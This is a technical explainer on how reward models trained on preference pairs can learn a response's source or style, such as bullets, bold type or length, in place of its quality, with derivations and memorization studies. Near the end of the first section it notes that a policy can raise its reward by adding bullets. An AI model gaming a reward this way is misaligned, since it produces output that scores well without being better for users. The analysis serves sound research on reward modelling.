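# Reward models that learn where a response came from instead of how good it is

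## Reward models, preference pairs and where the responses come from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to be higher for better responses. Developers of chat assistants use that number to train a language model. They train the reward model on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". If the chosen and rejected responses differ systematically in something besides quality, the reward model can learn that difference instead.

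Suppose a large language model writes every chosen response and a small one writes every rejected response. The large model uses a lot of bold type and bulleted lists, while the small model writes in plain paragraphs. A reward model can then score the chosen response higher nearly every time by detecting bold type and bullets, whether or not the answers are correct. Testing on held-out pairs from the same collection will not reveal this, because the same two models wrote them. Measurements come close to this simplified case. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took answers to school maths problems from larger and smaller models and reduced each answer to eleven style features, such as bullet points, bold text and a box around the result, but excluded length. A logistic regression on those features separated chosen from rejected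 responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, picked as an extreme case. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is chance.) School maths has unusually rigid formatting habits, and a logistic regression is not a reward model. The figures show how much a reward model could gain from style alone, but not how much it would use style in practice.

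### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models are built from language models. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes the usual change, in which a linear layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Nobody supplies target values for these scores, so the training has to work from comparisons. A rater can often say which of two answers is better even when they could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1.

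The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual label. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

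$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Because the loss depends only on those differences, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, so a score means nothing on its own.

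The loss does not include the reason for the label either. An annotator may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity before picking a response, but the reward model receives only the final choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) attributes superficial patterns, such as higher scores for longer answers, to this reduction of several judgements to one label. The reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the label, and such a feature is called a cue. Correctness is a cue if correct answers win more often. In the case of the two models, bold type is also a cue, but it is an artefact, meaning that it predicts the label only because of how the team collected the data.

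Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. A pair counts as correct regardless of which cue the model used to score the responses.

Once trained, the reward model takes over from the annotator. In reinforcement learning the language model (the "policy", $\pi$) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The policy usually pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, use the common form, maximising the average of

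$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. They also use the reward model more directly, by sampling four responses and keeping the one with the best score. Either way, a cue that raises the score becomes something the language model gets rewarded for producing.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore uses this log-ratio in the Bradley–Terry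 loss in place of the reward model's score. The log-ratio, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable training has made a response. Some versions, including the one that Curci and colleagues use, divide it by the number of tokens to weaken the effect of length. Because the loss has the same form, DPO can exploit the same cues as an explicit reward model.

### Ways of building preference pairs

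Which cues exist depends on the source of each response and on the type of label. The source is the process that produced the response, which can be a particular model, a person, an instruction to write well or badly, or an edit. A judged label comes from a person or model that compared the two responses, while a source-set label is assigned according to which source produced each response, without comparing them.

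Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, classify preference datasets by whether the two responses share a source and whether the label comes from a judge (typically a reward model) or a fixed ranking of the sources. Three combinations are common: same source with judged labels (SS-RM), different sources with judged labels (DS-RM), and different sources with fixed labels (DS-Fix). They built all three types of dataset from the same 60,000 prompts, so the types can be compared fairly directly.

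For same-source pairs, a team samples several responses from one model and lets a judge choose between them. Huang and Goyal drew five per prompt and kept the best and worst according to a reward model called ArmoRM. Because the same model wrote both responses, their source cannot predict the label. The label can still reflect a good deal of ordinary variation between samples, as well as any bias in the judge. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs sampled from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Only 42% of those differences concerned a relevant quality, such as truthfulness, and favoured the chosen response.

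Other datasets draw responses from a pool of models. In UltraFeedback, a widely used example, a judge rates several responses to each prompt. The highest-rated response is then paired with a randomly picked lower-rated one, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Strong models win more of these comparisons than weak ones, so their stylistic habits appear more often in the chosen responses. When Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for each prompt and used ArmoRM to choose between them, Gemma supplied roughly 70% of the chosen responses. A larger pool dilutes the habits of any one model but does not remove habits that strong models share, such as writing longer responses.

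A cheaper method skips the judge and takes the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected response from a weak one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng and colleagues used a model with 3 billion parameters for every chosen response and one with 1.5 billion for every rejected response. They claim that a language model can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses even when neither is good enough to imitate. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, have since used the method at a larger scale for its reasoning version. They did so because too few open reasoning models existed to form a diverse pool. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 200,000 prompts on which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one.

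With such a fixed pair, every consistent difference between the two models is a cue. Curci and colleagues work out how strong a cue it is. Let a feature such as bold type occur in a share $p_c$ of the large model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the small model's. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature, and flips a coin when both responses have it or both lack it, picks the chosen response with accuracy

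$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, a reward model can reach 70% accuracy from the source alone, and collecting more pairs does not lower that accuracy. The responses can also differ greatly in length. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, with a median gap of 510 characters, compared with 55% and 64 characters in a judged dataset from a pool of models. But the median gap between Olmo 2 7B and 1B was zero, so a check on length alone would have passed those pairs.

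Data cleaning can add another difference between chosen and rejected responses. The developers of Olmo 3 removed pairs whose chosen response failed a filter for topic or for mentions of model identity. They didn't filter rejected responses, reasoning that a flawed one may sharpen the contrast. As a result, a response that names the wrong developer can remain in the data only as a rejected response. The effect may be small, but this cue comes from the filtering, not from either model's style.

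Some preference datasets pair human writing with model output. In one pilot study, Huang and Goyal used the human solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as the chosen responses and answers by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the rejected ones. The human solutions had a higher density of digits. Human and model writing also differ in vocabulary, length and amount of explanation, and a reward model could use any of these differences to tell the two apart without checking the arithmetic.

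The two responses in a pair can also come from one model under different instructions. Lambert gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. The model writes the chosen poem with that constraint in its prompt and the rejected poem without it, and both are then paired with the constrained prompt. The poems are meant to differ in whether they follow the constraint, but they also differ in any side effects it has on rhythm or word choice. Kim and colleagues varied both instructions and model size. They ranked five configurations of LLaMA, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written sample conversations down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one, and derived the labels from the ranking. The sample conversations at the top were meant to elicit longer and more faithful answers with attention to format, so the labels reflected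 length and format as well as faithfulness.

Pairs of this kind don't fit neatly into the three categories in *DCRM*. If "source" means only the model, both responses come from the same source but the label is fixed, and no category covers that combination. If "source" includes the instruction, the pairs belong in DS-Fix. DS-Fix is the better place for them, because the reward model can learn to detect traces of the instruction much as it can learn to detect a model's style.

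Finally, a stronger model may revise a response, with the revision used as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Huang and Goyal credit both D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and Guo and colleagues with this approach, which is meant to keep the two responses nearly identical apart from the improvement. This leaves far fewer incidental differences, but those that remain consistently separate chosen from rejected responses, because only the chosen ones have passed through the reviser. If the reviser habitually adds a caveat at the end, the caveat predicts which response was chosen.

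### How the label can come to follow the source

A reward model that gives high scores to one source's style may do so for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The label records only the source when every pair ranks a strong model's response above a weak model's. A reward model that detects the source perfectly then reaches 100% accuracy. With enough data, the score that minimises the loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Such labels can still carry information about quality. The reward model that Kim and colleagues trained picked the better response in 76% of cases on a benchmark of 221 comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. However, they had first discarded pairs on which a second reward model, trained on ratings from a question-and-answer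 site, disagreed with their ranking, so the data also reflected some judgement of quality.

The label may also be a real judgement that happens to correlate with the source. In the judged Gemma and Mistral data, a reward model that only detected Gemma would be about 70% accurate. The other 30% are conflict pairs, in which the label goes against the source cue, and they penalise a reward model that relies on the source alone. When Huang and Goyal relabelled the same responses so that Gemma always won, they overturned the judge's verdict in roughly 30% of pairs, halved the average margin by which the judge scored chosen above rejected responses, and removed every conflict pair. Even with judged labels, though, there may be too much noise for conflict pairs to show whether a reward model has learned source or quality. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored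 five open preference datasets with an independent reward model, which agreed with the label on only 70–80% of pairs in four of them. The disagreements could be due to errors in the labels or in the reward model. With agreement that low, a reward model that reached 70% accuracy from the source alone would not look unusual.

The remaining possibility is that the judge really prefers the source's style. Lambert notes that human annotators often favour long or neatly formatted answers. Automated judges have biases too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model's family higher than other reward models do, by a slight but statistically significant margin. A reward model that learns the judge's preference has learned its labels correctly. The preference may still be objectionable, but changing how the responses are paired will not remove it, because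 the same judge would show it on same-source pairs too. Removing it requires better instructions or a different judge.

Showing a judge the same answer in both styles can, in principle, reveal whether the judge prefers one style or whether style is merely correlated with its verdicts. If the verdicts split evenly, style predicted the label only because it was correlated with other features of the answers. Real datasets may mix all three, for instance when the pool of models that wrote the responses includes one related to the judge model.

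Reward models can also fail on responses unlike their training data, which is a separate and more familiar problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, examines reward models under a shift in preferences between training and evaluation. This kind of failure can occur even when the training pairs have no flaws. When the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, the problem is within the training data, and test accuracy can stay high as long as the test pairs come from the same collection. The two problems occur together in reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes all the responses. The large model's formatting then no longer shows that the large model wrote a response, but it still gets a high score, so the policy can raise its score by adding bullets.

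## What the training objective learns when the two sides differ

When a response's source determines its label, the best score under the training objective is the log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the two sources. The derivation also shows why labels from a judge lead to a different result.

### When the source sets the label

For a single prompt $x$, suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$ and the rejected one comes independently from a distribution $q(y \mid x)$. When the source of a response determines its label, $p$ is the strong model's distribution over responses and $q$ is the weak model's.

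Now hide the labels and put the two responses in random order, as $y_1$ and $y_2$. Either the strong model wrote $y_1$ and the weak one $y_2$, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen response:

$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen} \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)\,q(y_2 \mid x)}{p(y_1 \mid x)\,q(y_2 \mid x) + q(y_1 \mid x)\,p(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into a logistic function:

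$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen} \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{q(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y_2 \mid x)}{q(y_2 \mid x)}\right).$$

If the true probability for a pair is $a$ and the reward model predicts $s$, the average loss on that pair is $-a\log s - (1-a)\log(1-s)$, which is smallest at $s = a$. The reward model predicts $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. To match the true probability on every pair, its scores must therefore be

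$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio.

Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, prove this for the general problem of ranking positive examples above negative ones. A reward model has to score each response on its own, so it cannot use an arbitrary function of the pair. They show that this restriction does not change the optimum for the logistic loss, because the best prediction for a pair is already a difference between two separate scores. Their theorem does not involve prompts and leaves a single constant free. They do not apply it to each prompt separately, but doing so is valid here because training never compares responses to different prompts.

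Menon and Williamson also show that the same scores are optimal for a classifier that predicts which source a single response came from. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) train such a classifier for language models in *Inverse-RLignment*. Their "discriminator" estimates the probability $D$ that a response came from a set of demonstrations, written by people or by a stronger model, rather than from the model in training. The best discriminator outputs $D = p/(p+q)$, so their reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then equals $\log(p/q)$.

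Sun and van der Schaar warn that such a reward model may learn choices of verb or response format that separate the two sources, and miss the qualities the demonstrations were meant to teach. They expect this to get worse as the two sources come closer in quality. This follows from the density ratio, in which anything both sources do equally often cancels out. If both models always answer an easy question correctly, correctness adds nothing to the score, and only other differences affect it. If the strong model repeats a popular misconception more often than the weak one, repeating it would raise the score.

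Their experiments are consistent with the warning but don't prove it. They used GPT-4 to write demonstrations, fine-tuned a smaller model on them, and then used several reward models to pick the best of that model's samples. The best reward model, which had learned to distinguish the smaller model's responses before and after fine-tuning, outperformed those that had learned to distinguish GPT-4's demonstrations from the smaller model's responses. But its training data also most resembled the responses it had to rank, which could explain part of its advantage. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) addresses the same concern by giving the classifier only a small, fixed set of interpretable features, so that a person can inspect the weight on each one.

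The formula breaks down if one source writes responses that the other never would. The ratio is then infinite or zero and, as *Bipartite Ranking* notes for perfectly separable data, the loss has no finite minimum. This can easily happen with generated text. Curci and colleagues, for instance, sampled with a setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses from one model have zero probability under the other. The scores then keep moving apart for as long as training runs. A wide gap between chosen and rejected scores can therefore arise just because the sources are easy to tell apart.

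DPO has the same optimum, with its implicit reward in place of $r$. The trained language model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)\big)^{1/\beta}$.

### A wrong answer with bullet points

An invented example shows how much quality and style each contribute to the log-ratio. A strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one. Bullet points appear in 80% of the strong model's responses and 30% of the weak model's. The strong model is correct 70% of the time and the weak model 55%. In this example, bullets and correctness are independent within each model, these shares hold for every prompt, and the reward model receives only these two features as input.

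Because format and correctness are independent within each side, the log-ratio is the sum of a format term and a correctness term. Bullets contribute $\log(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$ and plain text contributes $\log(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$. A correct answer contributes $\log(0.7/0.55) \approx 0.24$ and a wrong one contributes $\log(0.3/0.45) \approx -0.41$.

| Response | Share of strong model's responses | Share of weak model's responses | Best score |
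|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with bullets | 56% | 16.5% | 1.22 |
| Wrong, with bullets | 24% | 13.5% | 0.58 |
| Correct, plain | 14% | 38.5% | −1.01 |
| Wrong, plain | 6% | 31.5% | −1.66 |

The wrong answer with bullets scores about 1.59 points more than the correct plain one, so the best possible classifier prefers the wrong answer with probability 0.83. This matches the labels. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 1,113 compare a wrong answer with bullets to a correct plain one, and the strong model wrote the wrong answer in 924 of those, or 83%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that a single reward score is not the probability that a response is correct. In this example, the difference between two scores accurately gives the probability that the strong model wrote the first response and the weak model the second.

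Adding bullets to a plain answer raises its score by 2.23, while correcting a wrong answer raises it by 0.65. Correctness would count as much as bullets if the strong model were right about 92% of the time and the weak model were still right 55% of the time.

Using pairwise accuracy to choose between reward models makes the problem worse. On held-out pairs from the same two models, a detector that looks only for bullets gets 75%, while a perfect answer checker gets 57.5%, if both break ties at random. The best scores in the table reach 77.9%. A reward model that put correctness first and used bullets only to break ties would get only 70.5%, although most users would presumably prefer it.

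### When a judge sets the label

Suppose the responses stay the same, but a judge now reads both and picks one. The judge cares only about correctness, prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, and flips a coin when both are correct or both are wrong. The correct plain answer now wins in about 1,002 of the 1,113 pairs above. The scores that minimise the loss put correct answers 2.20 points above wrong ones and give bullets no weight.

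The argument about the loss on a single pair still applies, but $a$ is now the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. Since the judge sees only the text, that probability doesn't depend on who wrote it. The sources affect how often a given pair appears in the data, but not the best prediction for it. *Bipartite Ranking* also covers this case, as ranking from labelled pairs, and the best prediction there is the log-odds of the pair's label. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model recovers the judge's scores plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) restates a theorem of this kind for a large enough dataset that covers every possible response.

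Bullets still predict this judge's labels slightly, with 53% accuracy, because responses with bullets come more often from the strong model, which is more often right. But a reward model that can recognise correct answers gains nothing by also using bullets. If it uses them anyway, something other than the labels must be responsible.

The network may be unable to check the answers, in which case it has to rely on features it can detect. The best score based on bullets alone puts a response with bullets 0.19 points above a plain one. Even unlimited data would not remove this small bonus, and it would be larger if the strong model were right more often. For proofs or long programs, which are hard to check, this seems a likely way for a cue to affect the scores even with an unbiased judge.

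The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive because it puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, and people's combined preferences may not fit on one. Suppose a third of raters rank three kinds of response A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best scores depend on the distribution that the responses come from.

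The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. If C is very rare in the data, A scores about 0.69 above B, which matches the raters' preference. If nearly every response is of kind C, most comparisons involving A or B are against C, so A scores about 0.69 below C and B about 0.69 above it. The reward model then assigns probability 0.8 to B being preferred to A, even though two thirds of raters prefer A. For judged labels, the choice of sources therefore matters unless the judge's preferences fit the model.

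Limited coverage is another weakness, because the loss measures only the pairs in the dataset, and real datasets are far from covering all responses. If every correct answer in the data had bullets and every wrong one was plain, the labels would determine only the combined effect of correctness and bullets, and any division of that effect between the two would fit equally well. The classical theory of the Bradley–Terry model deals with contests in which each player competes many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory's guarantees do not carry over directly to a single network that must score all prompts and responses. A response in a preference dataset may appear in only one pair, so the network has to score new responses by the features they share with old ones.

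Small samples also produce cues by chance. If a phrase has no effect on the judge and appears in only one response in each of 20 pairs, it has about a 2% chance of landing in the chosen response at least 15 times. A large dataset contains many thousands of such phrases, so hundreds of them could look like useful cues.

Even with enough data to tell two features apart, a network may learn the easier one first. *DynaCF* (2026) uses the term "shortcut learning" for reliance on correlations that hold in the training data but do not match the intended task. Its examples for reward models include length, formatting, markers of confidence and template-like phrases. The shape of the loss helps explain why a shortcut can persist. The loss pushes the chosen and rejected scores apart with a strength of 0.5 when they are equal, but only 0.12 once the chosen response leads by 2 points. If a preference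 for bullets already ranks most pairs correctly, those pairs contribute little to learning anything else. Conflict pairs, in which the rejected response has the bullets, contribute much more (0.88 when the chosen response trails by 2 points). If there are few of them, training may end before the network has learned to check the answers.

Adding judged pairs can correct a reward model's reliance on cues that match the labels by chance, and with enough variety it can teach the model to separate bullets from correctness. When the source determines the label, adding pairs only makes the model's estimate of the density ratio more precise, including the part that comes from bullets.

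### Why a difference alone does not prove an artefact

It might seem that a clean dataset would have chosen and rejected responses with the same distribution of every feature, but useful labels rule that out. Suppose one model with distribution $m(y \mid x)$ writes both responses and a judge picks the winner. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a random response from the same model. The distributions of chosen and rejected responses are then

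$$p(y \mid x) = 2\,m(y \mid x)\,w(x,y), \qquad q(y \mid x) = 2\,m(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - w(x,y)\big).$$

The two distributions are identical only if every response wins exactly half the time. That can happen when the judge picks at random, or in a balanced cycle like the one above with A, B and C equally common. Otherwise, the judge's preferences make the distributions differ, even though both responses came from the same source.

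For example, suppose the model answers correctly 60% of the time and the judge again prefers correct answers 90% of the time. Correct answers then make up 79% of the chosen responses and 41% of the rejected ones. If the model also uses bullets in 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, bullets appear in 56% of chosen responses and 48% of rejected ones, and they predict the label with 54% accuracy. The judge ignored bullets and all the responses came from one model, so this correlation comes from the model using bullets more often in correct answers, not from how the responses were paired.

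When a judge picks the chosen response, the density ratio is no longer the optimal score, because the judge's choice makes the two sides depend on each other. Separating chosen from rejected responses is then a different task from learning the judge's preference. A classifier trained on single responses to separate the two would score correct answers 1.71 points above wrong ones, while training on pairs recovers the judge's actual gap of 2.20. The two methods agree when the response's source determines the label.

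### How much a single cue can predict

Curci and colleagues consider features one at a time. They separate features that the language model should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, from spurious ones that it should ignore, such as formatting. In their ideal dataset, no rule based on a single spurious feature would be more than 50% accurate. This ideal is too strict as a test for artefacts, because the single-model example above falls short of it despite having no fault in its construction.

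If a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones have the feature, picking the response with the feature is right outright with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$, and a coin flip wins half of the ties. Adding these gives

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r).$$

If the feature is more common on the rejected side, the rule can pick the response without it, so the general formula uses the absolute difference, $|p_c - p_r|$. The paper's proof assumes a fixed pair of models that write independently, but the formula holds without this assumption. The rule's advantage over chance is half the difference between how often only the chosen response has the feature and how often only the rejected one has it, and that difference always equals $p_c - p_r$. The formula therefore also works for judged labels, and it gives the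 53% and 54% above.

Testing cues one at a time can understate the problem when there are many of them. If 100 independent features each appear in 55% of chosen responses and 45% of rejected ones, any single feature predicts the label with only 55% accuracy, but picking the response with more of the features is right about 92% of the time.

Averages over a whole dataset can also hide a cue. Suppose the strong model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, the weak model does the reverse, and half the prompts belong to each subject. Headings then appear in half of each model's responses, so across the whole dataset they don't help predict the label. Within each subject, however, they predict it with 80% accuracy. Because the reward model always sees the prompt, it can learn to favour headings in maths and penalise them in coding, even though the opposite gaps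 cancel in the overall average. Curci and colleagues state more generally that the same formula applies within any group of prompts, using the shares for that group.

Their result for a pool of models explains why drawing on more models might help. For each prompt, two models from the pool respond, and some criterion decides which response is chosen. A cue's accuracy then depends on the average gap $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs of models. With a single fixed pair, the gap is the same every time, but in a pool, the model that uses more bullets may write the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in another, so the gaps can offset each other.

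The proposition that spurious features cancel completely when responses from different models are pooled rests on two assumptions. The first is that the criterion responds only to features the language model should learn, which fails if the judge likes bullet points. The second is that the spurious feature is uncorrelated with those desirable features across the pool. Habits that strong models share, such as writing longer answers, are correlated with quality and so survive pooling. Curci and colleagues treat this remaining correlation as a property of the models and leave it for future work. They also note that the models must vary within each subject, so pooling helps little if one pair of models writes all the maths answers and another pair writes all the code. Training on pooled data improved results for most of the language models they trained, but not all.

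The proposition also considers only one feature at a time, while a reward model can combine them. Suppose two strong models write all the chosen responses in a pool and two weak models write all the rejected ones, with each model writing half of the responses on its side. One strong model uses bullets without bold type, and the other uses bold type without bullets. One weak model uses both, and the other uses neither. Bullets and bold type then each appear in half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, so neither feature alone predicts the chosen response better than chance. But the chosen response is always the one with exactly one of the two features, and a neural network can learn that rule.

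## What reward models have been found to pick up from their training data

Comparing the habits of two sources shows which cues a reward model could use, but finding out which ones it does use requires training a reward model and examining its scores. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) made the most detailed attempt so far in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They trained reward models on two collections of human preferences and looked for pairs that a model could rank only if it had trained on them.

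### Counterfactual memorization

For each preference pair they compare two averages. One is the average probability that reward models assign to the correct label when the pair was in their training data. The other is the same average for reward models that never saw the pair. The difference between the two is called counterfactual memorization:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

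If reward models trained on a pair give the correct label an average probability of 95%, and models not trained on it give 40%, the pair's CM is 0.55. CM is zero whenever the two averages are equal, whether both are 95% or both are 30%, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyse each average separately.

A shortcut that works throughout a dataset does not raise CM. For example, if the strong model always uses bullet points and the weak one never does, a reward model that only detects bullet points ranks held-out pairs as well as training pairs. High values appear on pairs where the shortcut favors the wrong response. Models that never saw such a pair follow the shortcut and get the label wrong, while a model that trained on it may have learned the exception. Pairs with high CM can therefore reveal a shortcut that the reward model applies everywhere else.

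To estimate the averages, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, so that every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They kept or removed all of a user's conversations together, because a reward model could otherwise learn that person's taste from the remaining ones. Each reward model started from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a set of added weights, about 2% of the total. Accuracy on held-out data peaked after one pass through the training data, but training ran for three, which gave the models more opportunity to memorize.

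In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 1 to 100. In the opening turn of a conversation, up to four responses came from a pool of 21 models. The model that won the opening turn then wrote both responses in each later turn. PRISM therefore contains pairs from different models as well as pairs from the same model. Each later turn can supply only one pair, so at least two thirds of the 57,900 pairs must come from opening turns.

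In the other dataset, COMMUNITY, users picked the best of four responses, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so a response's source cannot predict any label. Verhoeven and colleagues used the English-language part, which has about 770 users in India and the United States and 137,000 pairs. Both datasets have judged labels, since people read the responses before choosing.

Verhoeven and colleagues described every response by 84 features. Most came from automatic classifiers for emotions, politeness and "dialog acts" such as apologising or giving an opinion. Others measured length and complexity, compliance with the request, or sycophancy. For each pair, they calculated the difference between the chosen and rejected responses on each feature and added information from the datasets, including which models wrote the responses, who the user was and how strongly the user preferred the chosen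 response. A small neural network used these inputs to predict how well the reward models ranked each pair. On PRISM, it explained 56% of the variance for training pairs, 52% for held-out pairs and 39% for the difference between them. The figures for COMMUNITY were 63%, 38% and 33%.

### Model identity in PRISM

The identity of the models that wrote the two responses was the strongest determinant in PRISM. Verhoeven and colleagues measured a feature's effect by how far it moved the network's prediction on average. Model identity had an effect of 0.47 on training pairs, 0.44 on held-out pairs and 0.45 on CM. The strength of the user's preference had the next largest effect on CM, at 0.25. The reward models never received the chatbots' names, so they could only have picked up identity from the text.

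When a user rejected a response from one of the generally better-liked models, reward models that had trained on the pair were moderately worse than usual at predicting the user's choice. Reward models that had not trained on it were much worse, especially when the user preferred a response from one of the least-liked models. Reward models appear to score responses from certain models higher and to memorize the exceptions in their training data.

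Reward models also performed substantially worse on same-source pairs, in which one model had written both responses. The drop was largest on training pairs, so even repeated training did not fit those labels as well. Performance should fall like this if a reward model loses a cue it relies on. However, same-source pairs in PRISM come only from later turns, and only from a model that the user had already picked, so they differ from the other pairs in more than their source. COMMUNITY consists entirely of same-source pairs, and reward models reached 69% accuracy on it, compared with 63% on PRISM. The datasets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but reward models can evidently still rank responses that share a source.

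It is harder to say whether model identity is an artefact here. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the effect to each model's idiosyncratic style. Yet the reward models ranked the 21 chatbots much as the users did (Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85), and the 84 features don't directly measure whether an answer is correct. If one chatbot is more often right, that advantage will appear in the regression as an effect of its identity. A reward model that scored every answer purely on quality would also favour the better chatbots, and it would also fail on held-out pairs in which a user happened to prefer the weaker one. The result therefore establishes that the scores follow the source, but not how much of this is due to style and how much to quality.

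A second measure also weakens the claim about memorization. By itself, model identity accounted for 27% of the variance in performance on training pairs and 12% on held-out pairs, but only 2% of the variance in CM, compared with 21% for the strength of the user's preference. A feature can change many predictions substantially and still explain little on its own if other features offset it. Model identity clearly helps predict how well a reward model ranks a pair, but the evidence that it determines which pairs the reward model memorizes is much weaker.

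Preference strength had a large effect in both datasets. Reward models fitted training pairs better when the user strongly preferred the chosen response, but this helped much less on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as a model widens the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly, when it would do better to memorize the close pairs. In PRISM, part of this effect may come from the training method, because they included the gap between the user's ratings in the loss. The effect was also strong in COMMUNITY, where they did not do this, but they had to estimate preference strength there from prompts that several users had answered.

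### Recruitment waves and compliance

In COMMUNITY, which has no source differences for reward models to exploit, facts about the user had the second-largest effect on CM. Most of that effect came from the roughly 14% of users with no more than a secondary education. Reward models ranked these users' pairs much worse when the pairs were not in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or choice of topic, but almost everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's developers added to reach less educated people.

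They conclude that the reward models memorized a trace of how the dataset was created. The mechanism must be indirect, because a user's education is the same for both responses in a pair and so cannot by itself explain why a reward model scores one higher. At most, a reward model could infer from the prompt what kind of person was asking and reward different features accordingly, much as it could learn to favour headings in maths and penalise them in coding. A simpler possible explanation is that these users had unusual or less consistent preferences, which a reward model trained mostly on other people would predict badly even if it had learned nothing about recruitment. The reward models did rank this group's pairs less well even in training, though the drop was smaller.

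Most of the text features had larger effects on held-out pairs than on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization, because the reward model applies a simple rule when it has not seen the answer. In PRISM, for example, whether a response fully complied with the request had an average effect of 0.13 on held-out pairs and 0.07 on training pairs, and the gap was wider for partial compliance (0.14 and 0.05). Reward models generalized easily to pairs in which the user preferred the response that complied, but they generally had to memorize pairs in which the user preferred a refusal.

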